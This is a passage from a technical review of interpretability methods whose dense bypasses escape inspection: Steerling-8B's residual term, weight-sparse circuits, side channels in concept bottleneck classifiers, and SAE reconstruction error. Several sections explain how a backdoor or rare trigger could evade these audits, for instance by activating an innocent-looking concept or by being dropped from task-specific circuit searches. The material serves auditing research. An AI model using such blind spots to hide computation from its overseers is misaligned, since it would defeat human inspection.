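Concept contribution is about 0.93 for both tokens, higher than Steerling-8B's average. Refusal scores higher on the concepts alone, by 8.0 to 7.5, but the residual term reverses the order. Safety depends on the difference between competing scores, and a small term can determine which score is higher when the large terms are nearly equal.

Concept contribution can also be high when the concepts' effects cancel out. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual term adds 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, although the whole score equals the residual term. The measure also counts unknown concepts as explained, even though nobody assigned them a meaning before training. And like FVU, it is an average, so rare prompts barely affect it.

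### What happened without the residual term

The developers could have left ε out, which would have forced concept contribution to 1. They tested this by training two models of about a billion parameters, one with ε and one without. The model without ε had a worse validation loss from the start and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible of four continuations, it levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Guessing would score 0.25, so removing the bypass eliminated almost half of the model's gain over chance. Guide Labs kept the term because it judged this drop in performance too large, especially as nobody knew how the drop would grow with model size.

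The experiment shows how much the residual term ε helps performance when a model is trained with it, but not what the term carries in Steerling-8B, because the developers trained two small models rather than deleting ε from a finished one. The loss of performance without ε may come from many ordinary details of language that neither set of concepts captures well.

An earlier account from the same company is hard to reconcile with this result. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) gave the formula as h̄ = k̂ + û, with no residual term, and described the direct path from the hidden state to the output as removed. Yet they found that models with and without the concept module had almost the same benchmark scores throughout training. They may have left out a term that their models had, or how much removing the path hurts performance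 may depend on training details that changed between the two accounts.

With the bypass term in place, making a model readable reduces its performance only slightly. Madsen and colleagues found that adding the concept module shifted the relationship between compute and performance by a small, roughly fixed amount. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. That comparison can't separate the effect of readability from the effects of data and compute. But one would expect the loss to be small, because the design still lets all information through.

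### Two limits of the exact split

Substituting the definition of ε into the formula for h̄ gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When the finished model runs without any intervention, the concept module's output is therefore identical to its input. Replacing the concepts with random directions would not change the predictions, because ε would absorb the difference. The split of each score would still be exact, so exactness alone is no evidence that the concepts describe what the model is doing. That evidence has to come from training, where dropout makes the output differ from the input, and from tests of the concepts themselves.

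One such test is steering, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden states and checks whether the text changes to match. After pretraining, steering worked only partly, and about a third of the concepts never became active no matter how strongly the researchers steered. Training the model to respond to steering raised the average score from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how clearly the text expressed the chosen concept. Text without steering scored 0.03. This shows that many of the concepts influence the output, but not that they account for everything the model does with the same information.

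The other limit is that the concept module comes after the last of the model's 32 transformer layers, which are as dense as those in any other model. The split can show that a concept called "network security" raised a word's score, but not why the concept was active. If a backdoor in those layers activates an innocent-looking concept, its effect goes through the readable channel and ε can be zero. When the model processes later text, attention also retrieves what the dense layers stored about earlier text, so a signal can travel from a trigger at the start of a prompt to an answer much further on without passing through a concept on the way.

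Madsen and colleagues offer guarantees for particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a score, and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Their case is reasonable for those questions, because known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual term ε are separate channels that anyone can inspect, and the contribution of each to every score is known. An auditor can flag answers where ε contributes an unusual amount or changes which token scores highest, as in the example above, whereas an ordinary transformer has nothing comparable to flag.

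The separation also makes the ablation test from the start of this reference easy to run. An auditor can keep k̂ and û fixed, set ε to zero, and see whether the model's refusals change. Only the output matrix comes after the concept module, so no later features can change in response and complicate the result. Dropout has already exposed the model to states with some of ε missing, which should reduce the general damage from removing it. The auditor would still need harmful prompts to learn about harmful behaviour, since the published averages come from ordinary held-out text.

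The readable channel can also carry hidden information. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Training encourages leakage because it rewards good predictions regardless of what the concepts mean. To limit this, the developers fed the correct labels into the concept module part of the time. In the billion-parameter tests, the match between the concepts and their labels reached 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they kept doing this half of the time, but stalled at about 2.6 when they phased it out. Language performance was the same in both cases, so benchmarks did not reveal that the labels had lost much of their meaning.

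Ismail and colleagues tested whether labelled information ends up outside the labelled channel. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to detect the labelled concepts, and these did better on the concept representations than on the rest. This is reassuring for concepts that someone thought to label, but the test can't cover a trigger nobody knows about, because there is no label to train a probe on.

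### Making the weights sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead removed almost all the connections inside the model. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. The readable parts are the model's own neurons and weights, so there is no skip matrix or residual term beside them.

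Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks needed 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, and when they removed the circuit alone, performance fell sharply. These tests give stronger evidence than an exact split of the output, because they cover the computation from the input onwards.

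The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model works out how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text and storing the result as the size of a single value. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Very long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

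Some density remains. Sparsity limits what each part reads from and writes to the residual stream, but the stream itself may hold many nonzero values at once. About a quarter of activations are nonzero where the researchers enforced sparsity. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. A value's size can also carry information, as the bracket example shows, so describing when the value is active doesn't fully explain it.

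A larger gap for an auditor is that each circuit is specific to a chosen task. The search keeps only the parts of the model needed for that task's prompts. If the model also had a backdoor and no prompt contained its trigger, the search would discard the backdoor as irrelevant. The backdoor would still be visible among the model's few remaining weights, but nobody would have examined it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a single weight can be understood across all the text a model was trained on. Their test sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short program meant to recognise those positions, for example "the token is a three-digit number beginning with 2". To check the program, they restore the weight only at the positions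 the program picks out, and then only at the others. The first restoration should recover at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%, and the program may pick out no more than half of all positions. The program must also work on text that wasn't used to write it.

By this standard, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights were robustly interpretable in one of the models from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in another sparse model. The shares in two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. So sparsity helps a lot, but at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. For the weights that do pass, the description covers only when they matter and doesn't explain what they do. The sample included only MLP weights.

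Weights behind a rare trigger would be especially hard to find this way. Suppose a weight raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10 million and has no effect elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.0000005, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat measurements below 0.000001 as noise. A test text of ordinary length probably wouldn't contain the trigger, and the measured effect would then be exactly zero.

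### What it costs to close the bypass

Weight sparsity requires by far the most compute of these designs. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Larger models did give a better trade-off between ability and readability, and better training methods could reduce the compute needed. But they think such models are unlikely ever to match the ability of the best dense ones, partly because chips process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently.

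For this reason, they also tried to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. Changing a readable value in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, strongly in one task and less so in another. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. Whatever it fails to translate is a reconstruction error, so using this method to explain a model that people actually use brings back the dense bypass.

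One compromise is to make only part of the model sparse. The second sparse model in the weight-by-weight test, which Drori trained in 2026 on simple stories, has a sparse core and a dense output stage. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this recovers more of the lost ability than making everything sparse. The design is nearly the opposite of Steerling-8B, which has dense transformer layers and a readable part at the end. An auditor could follow more of the reasoning in Drori's model, but would have to treat the output stage as unread.

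The ParityTransformer, the GPT-2-sized model in which Mack and colleagues avoided a bypass, may offer a less demanding way to do without one. Its training overhead is manageable, whereas removing Steerling-8B's residual term carries a larger penalty and using sparse weights a much larger one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though, and Guide Labs worried about its own ablation because penalties at small scale may not predict those at large scale. Closing the bypass also forces computation that would have gone around the features to go through them, and experience with concept leakage suggests that the features' labels could then stop matching what they carry.

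## Classifiers with a side channel beside their named concepts

Steerling-8B's concept layer adapts an older, simpler design, the concept bottleneck classifier, where researchers can measure a bypass more directly. Such a classifier sorts images or texts into fixed classes in two steps. An encoder turns the input into a list of concept values, such as 0.9 for "curved beak", and a second part, the head, then predicts the class from those values alone. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues surveyed more than 100 of these models in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) and found that most use a linear head, which lets a person see how much each concept counted toward the prediction. A user can also correct a wrong concept value and get a new prediction.

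The design's weakness is that the head can't use anything the concept list leaves out. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 classes of images that fall into 20 groups of five. The concepts name only the group, so even perfect concept values leave five candidates, and the head is right 20% of the time. The classifier scored 11% with the concept values it predicted and 20% with the true ones. Accuracy rose to 60% with a side channel, a short list of unlabelled numbers that the network computes from the same image and passes to the head. Extending the concept list would also help, but someone has to think of the missing concepts and label them in the training data.

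Real concept lists have similar gaps. The usual test bed is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which most researchers use 112 yes-or-no concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers only on the concepts annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas popular concept models exceed 70%. Part of the difference may be harmless, since the annotations are noisy and images show gradations that yes-or-no labels can't record. The information behind the rest has to reach the head either inside the concept values or by bypassing them.

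### Leakage: extra information inside the concept values

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), illustrate concept leakage with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts can't separate them. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The head can then classify the animal by which number is larger. A user sees that both concepts are correct, but not why the model chose cat or dog. If the user sets both values to 1, the head can do no better than chance at separating the two animals.

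How much information leaks depends partly on the training objective. Developers often train both steps together to minimize a weighted sum of concept error and class error. Havasi and colleagues trained a CUB classifier this way. With equal weights, it identified 75.4% of the birds and got every concept right on 47.7% of the images. When they cut the weight on concept error to 0.01, it identified 82.1% of the birds but got every concept right on only 0.1% of the images.

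Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores for leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the concept's predicted value, cᵢ its true value and y the class. H(y) is the entropy of the class, a measure of how uncertain it is, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" is the same for both animals, so the second term is 0. The predicted value identifies the animal completely, so the first term is 1, and so is the score. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

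ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

This score is positive if two predicted concept values share more information with each other than the true values do. Parisini and colleagues average both scores over all concepts.

To test the scores, they replaced every concept value with the true one and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this loss. Two classifiers for images of coloured shapes were both 100% accurate on concepts and classes, but the loss was zero for one and 67 percentage points for the other. Across six datasets, the correlation between the loss and the leakage score was 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL. CTL therefore accounts for 29% to 71% of the variation in the loss, so it is a useful warning sign but not a substitute for editing the concepts. All six datasets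 were synthetic and had at most six concepts.

CTL has since come into wider use, for example in *CBM-Bench* (2026), but it measures only what the concept values contain. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for one architecture, against 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. That architecture predicts the class from the image and hardly depends on its concepts, so the low score doesn't mean that it follows them.

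Rounding every concept value to yes or no stops the trick with 0.95 and 0.90, but not all leakage. In the usual version of CUB, a majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels, so the 112 answers can serve as a code for the species. An encoder can recognise the species from the head and predict "striped wing" without using the wing. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted an encoder to small patches of the image, the share of birds they could identify from its concept values fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the values for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head.

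### Side-channel reliance: predictions that go round the concepts

A prediction can also bypass accurate, leak-free concepts if the model has a side channel. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues built an early model of this kind, which rounded its concepts to prevent leakage and added up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no values to make up for missing concepts. They found that correcting the concepts worked almost as well as in a model trained on the complete list of concepts, although others had worried that such a model would put the class itself in the side channel and ignore corrections.

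Zabounidis and colleagues showed a year later that this test isn't enough. They gave bird classifiers the true concepts, then the concepts of another image chosen at random, then a random side channel. The bird dataset, CUB, has 200 species, so guessing would score 0.5%.

| Bird classifier | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
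| Side channel, no remedy | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an unrestricted side channel, correcting the concepts raised accuracy from 79% to 93%, which suggests the head uses them. But replacing them with another bird's concepts lowered accuracy by only four points. The classifier could make nearly all its correct predictions without correct concepts, even though the concept list was complete enough for a classifier without a side channel to reach 99% accuracy.

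The two penalties in the table are meant to keep information about the concepts out of the side channel. The first penalises correlation, as Steerling-8B's independence loss does, and left accuracy at 61% with the wrong concepts. The second penalises mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are fully independent. It worked much better, though it lowered normal accuracy by three points and the classifier still identified 19% of the birds with the wrong concepts. With the noisier per-image labels, the second penalty left accuracy with the wrong concepts at 54%, presumably because the concepts were too unreliable for the head to depend on.

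Some models have a bypass within their concept representations rather than in a separate path. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector and passes the vectors to the head, but shows the user only a score for each concept. Saralajew and colleagues compared such a model's accuracy on the CUB bird dataset with that of a simple classifier trained only on the displayed scores. With per-image labels, the model reached 67.5% and the classifier 52.2%. A classifier trained on the vectors reached 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors, which users don't see. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

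### Measuring reliance and training against it

Keeping concept information out of a side channel is not the same as making the head use the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, therefore measure use directly. They run a classifier once normally and once with the side channel's contents replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, and count how often the two predictions agree:

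SIS = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[y(xᵢ) = ȳ(xᵢ)]

Here y(xᵢ) is the normal prediction for input i, ȳ(xᵢ) is the prediction without the side channel's information, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if not. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is an ablation test with a yes-or-no outcome for each input, and a high score means the model relies little on the side channel.

This differs from the completeness score, an earlier measure by Havasi and colleagues that estimates what fraction of the relevant information the concepts contain. Suppose the concepts contain all of it, but the head gives them zero weight and uses a single side-channel number that already encodes the class. The completeness score is then perfect, even though the concepts don't show how the model reached its answer.

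Debot and Marra tested several designs on two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the labels "male", "young" and "attractive". The concepts are other attributes, such as blond hair, which are not enough to determine the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify both digits, so they are enough to determine the sum. Classifiers trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets. On MNIST-Addition, this happened even when the head was a neural network that could have learned addition from the concepts alone.

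Their remedy puts the comparison into training, which then maximises

log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β D

The first two terms reward correct classes and correct concepts. D measures how far the normal prediction is from the one made without the side channel's information, and α and β set the weights. On MNIST-Addition, the penalty let classifiers with neural-network heads reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel. On CelebA, the most accurate classifier with a linear head scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Its largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Stronger penalties made predictions less dependent on the side channel but reduced accuracy more.

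The penalty also did better than dropout, which Guide Labs uses on Steerling-8B's residual term. In Debot and Marra's CelebA test, dropout on the side channel raised SIS only up to the point where accuracy began to fall.

Simplifying the readable part of a model can push computation into parts that people don't read. A linear head can't compute XOR from two concepts, but it can if the side channel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first". On MNIST-Addition, classifiers with linear heads were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. In models without a side channel, Parisini and colleagues found that a head too simple for the task causes leakage, which rose in seven of nine comparisons.

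The low scores of the unpenalised classifiers may somewhat overstate their reliance on the side channel. For many of them, Debot and Marra replaced the side channel's contents with an average over the training set, which may not resemble any input the head received in training. The penalised classifiers learned their own replacement. The bird experiment avoids this problem because it swapped in concepts from real images, and it also showed heavy reliance.

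### What researchers do with the side channel now

No single method has replaced the separation penalties of 2023, and Knab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate the newer ones. One alternative is to use the side channel only during training. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Bhan, Choho and colleagues train a text classifier with a side channel, add concepts until the side channel's share of the decision stops falling, and then remove the side channel. The finished classifiers' accuracy was within a point of the original model's on news topics and 2.5 to 5 points lower on medical abstracts. To reduce leakage, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises concept values for carrying information about the input that the class doesn't require, and it reports much less leakage on three image datasets.

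*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove the extra information, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage or a side channel will usually be too inaccurate to be worth using. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a classifier with 500 extra unlabelled values scored 73.3%, against 47.6% for one restricted to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the larger model to predict the right class when given the true concepts, and it then responded well to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of the larger model's five largest weights matched those of the restricted model, compared with about 4.5 between two restricted models that differed only in their random starting point.

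This is a good argument for keeping a side channel in a bird classifier, but it is less reassuring for an audit. 500 smaller weights can together outweigh the five largest, and a model that responds to corrections can still base its prediction partly on other information. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign, but they want to know where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts with the model's accuracy.

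### What carries over to harmful behaviour

The result most relevant to safety is that these classifiers used a side channel they didn't need. On MNIST-Addition the concepts were sufficient, and nobody had planted anything in the side channel, but it was available and nothing in training discouraged its use. A language model trained with a dense bypass could likewise use it to decide, for example, whether to refuse a request, even if the readable concepts contain everything needed for that decision.

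The classifiers provide little evidence about whether the contents of a bypass would be harmful. Their side channels carried information that helped predict the label the developers wanted, and the models had no hidden goals. They also had at most a few hundred possible answers, and every image had a known correct one. The leakage scores can't be computed without a true value for each concept, and features that a language model learned without labels have no such values.

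SIS transfers more easily because refusing or complying is also a choice between two classes, so an auditor could run an ablation test on dangerous prompts and count the changed decisions. How much that count shows depends on the sample. For an agreement of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use yields about 56% to 64%. If the decision stayed the same on all of 1,000 dangerous prompts, the auditor could rule out only a rate of change above about 0.3% on prompts of that kind. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million prompts with no changes.

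## How large the reconstruction error is and how much structure it has

Unlike Steerling-8B, most language models have no built-in readable parts. When an auditor uses an SAE or transcoder to read them, the reconstruction error is the dense bypass. Measurements on ordinary models show that this error is substantial and far from random. If it were random noise, it would be a poor place for unsafe computation.

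### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's error follows a simple rule. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text, collected about 247,000 activations per set-up and computed the errors that published SAEs made on them. They then fitted two linear regressions to 150,000 of the activations and checked the predictions on the rest:

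‖ε(x)‖² ≈ aᵀx

ε(x) ≈ Bx

The vector a predicts the squared length of the error, and the matrix B predicts the whole error vector. Both regressions also include a constant. Across SAEs, layers and models, the length regression accounted for 70–95% of the variation, and the vector regression for 15–72%, often about half.

This is surprising because the SAE receives the same activation x as the regression. If a plain matrix can recover half of what the SAE missed, the SAE must be failing systematically in certain directions. The Gemma reconstructions are also about 10% too short, but this shrinkage doesn't explain all of the predictable error. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, whereas the measured similarity was about 0.5.

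### Three sources of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that doesn't fit into a few directions. They also assume that an SAE learns only the most common features, and those imperfectly. The error then has three parts:

ε(x) = absent features + dense part + introduced error

Absent features are those the SAE hasn't learned. Introduced error comes from features it has learned but rebuilds with the wrong direction or strength.

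A linear regression can partly separate these sources of error. If an absent feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, projecting x onto that direction recovers the feature, and projection is linear. The error the SAE introduces depends on which features it switches on, so this error is mostly nonlinear. Engels and colleagues therefore attribute the linearly predictable error mainly to absent features and the dense part, and the rest mainly to the SAE.

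They checked this on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They took an SAE's outputs, which are sparse sums by construction, hid some of the features, and added noise either to the activation or to the reconstruction. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activation, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstruction. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so it relies on real features resembling those the SAE found.

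The evidence from real errors is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear part of a Gemma 2 9B SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points easier to explain. Both differences are in the expected direction, but if the linear part were mostly missing sparse features, one might expect a new SAE to explain more than 46% of its variance.

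Dense structure ends up in the error for a mathematical reason. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers variation that spreads evenly over n directions and a sparse code that may use only K of them at a time. However well it is trained, the code captures at most a fraction of the variation on the order of K log(n)/n. For 64 active features and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that expression is about 0.15, up to a constant factor.

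Some dense structure does get into the features, though. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and finds that they tend to form pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Suppose one feature reads and writes along v and its partner along −v. Together they output

ReLU(vᵀx) v − ReLU(−vᵀx) v = (vᵀx) v

because one of the two ReLU terms is always zero. The pair simply copies one coordinate of the activation, as a skip matrix of rank one would. An auditor can therefore meet a small dense bypass inside the list of supposedly sparse features.

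### What larger SAEs remove

Larger SAEs leave less error, but the improvement slows down. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at about 60 active features per token, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted:

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

An SAE's width is its number of features. On this curve, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million features leaves about 22%, and none gets below 18.6%. According to the survey, this floor is an extrapolation for one kind of tool and doesn't rule out a lower error with another method.

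Nearly all of the improvement from larger SAEs comes from the linearly predictable error, as one would expect if they pick up features that smaller SAEs lack. As width grows, the nonlinear error stays roughly constant in the middle layers and falls somewhat in other layers. The nonlinear error also falls when the SAE can use more features at a time. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful search lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

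Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicts a large SAE's error well. An auditor could therefore use a small SAE, which takes less compute, to find the passages that a large one would also largely fail to capture. SAEs on earlier parts of the model may capture some of the missing information, since their outputs predicted up to about 10% of the error.

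Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense side channel to the SAE itself. The rank has to be low because an unrestricted matrix could copy the whole activation without using the SAE's features.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

FVU can make the error look much smaller than it is. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous on a few tokens, often including the first one in a text. Early MLPs write these massive activations, which make other tokens attend to those few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, studied ten models and found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction.

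Let V be the total variance and w the share along this dominant direction. Let E₁ be the mean squared error along it and E₂ the error in all other directions. The two errors are perpendicular, so they add up:

FVU = (E₁ + E₂) / V

Only (1 − w)V of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, so the FVU there is

FVU_rest = E₂ / ((1 − w)V)

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, and E₁ is less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping it makes E₂/V equal to the FVU, which gives

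FVU_rest ≈ FVU × 1/(1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890 and an FVU of 0.00037 (99.96% explained) becomes 0.33. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it. Four of them show how much the two figures can differ:

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | FVU | FVU outside it | FVU outside it, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
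| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

Judged by FVU, the Qwen SAE is 180 times more accurate than the Gemma one. Outside the dominant direction, it is less accurate.

Including the dominant direction lowers the FVU of some published SAEs much more than others. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which Engels and colleagues used, the FVU outside that direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the total, so their figures should still be valid. It is about twice the total in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times the total in Qwen Scope. Dropping the most extreme 0.8% of tokens removes nearly all of the gap in Qwen Scope.

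### Giving the dominant direction its own bypass

Delisle and Tan then built a rank-one bypass, much like the low-rank channel that Engels and colleagues had proposed. They subtracted the dominant component from each activation, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the SAE's output, so only one number per token bypasses the features.

The bypass helped because a sparse code represents the dominant direction, v, badly. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v. Features pointing along cos θ·v + sin θ·u and cos θ·v − sin θ·u add up to a multiple of v, because their u parts cancel. Common training objectives that limit only the number of active features don't favour one u over another, so each training run can produce different features. Removing one feature from such a pair breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes that feature look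 important.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked each SAE's features by how much removing them hurt the model. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who studied the top features would mostly have been studying features that depended on the random starting point.

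With the bypass, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. The loss added by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model fell by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–11% in the others. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active features for the dominant direction, and the bypass freed those features to represent other things.

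The extra number per token does not explain most of the improvement in reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan offset it by allowing only 63 active features, the SAEs kept 99% of the improvement for Qwen and 68–80% for three other models.

It's less clear that individual features became easier to understand. Language models wrote descriptions of the top features, and these descriptions predicted the features' activity better with the bypass than without it for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The gain in reproducibility doesn't strictly need a bypass. Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from an existing SAE's ranking raised the share with a match to 77.5–96%, though it didn't change the reconstruction.

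Still, the experiment is good evidence that a dense bypass can help readability when it takes over a signal that sparse features represent poorly. A bypass this narrow is much easier to monitor than a full skip matrix, because an auditor knows its direction and can plot its single value at every token.

### What skip transcoders gain from the matrix

Paulo and colleagues measured two things when they compared skip transcoders with SAEs. They inserted each tool into the model and recorded the increase in loss. They also had a language model describe about 500 features and then use the descriptions to judge new examples. In the detection test, it decided which texts activate a feature, and in the fuzzing test, whether the highlighted words are the ones that do. These are the results with 32 active features:

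| Model | Tool | Increase in loss | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 1.60% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 0.53% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 1.10% | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder without skip matrix | 1.23% | 85.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 0.73% | 86.4% | 80.9% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder did a third as much damage as the SAE and had more readable features. But the two differ in two ways. The SAE rebuilds the MLP's output from that output, while the skip transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input and also has a skip matrix. The Pythia results separate the effects of these differences. Most of the gain in readability came from predicting the output from the input, which by itself slightly increased the damage. Adding the skip matrix then reduced the damage by about 40% and improved readability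 a little more.

The bypass therefore improved fidelity without making the features worse, but the improvement comes from the part of the tool that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a tool for one MLP into a tool for the whole residual stream. This would usually lower the FVU, because the identity matrix copies the existing residual stream perfectly, but the features and errors would not change.

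### Switching the dense part on and off

Unlike a skip matrix, the gated linear maps of Lindsey and colleagues do not apply to every input. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms computes

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

The gate φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) is zero for most t on any given input. Each matrix UₜVₜ has a rank between 32 and 512, so one active matrix can respond to hundreds of directions, whereas a transcoder feature responds to only one.

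On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders with the same number of active units and 1,024 times as much training compute. The gap may be partly due to poor tuning of the largest transcoders. In another model, the mixtures also responded to small input changes more like the original MLP did, while transcoders matched its responses less well as they grew. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders break computation into too many pieces. For addition, transcoders learned separate features for individual sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, instead of a general procedure.

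The mixtures split some of the dense computation into pieces that are active under conditions an auditor can understand. One matrix was active on full stops, for example, and another on Spanish text. The matrices' effects were hard to interpret, so the auditor would know when a dense step happens but often not what it computes. The work is preliminary, and some of the matrices seemed to have no clear role.

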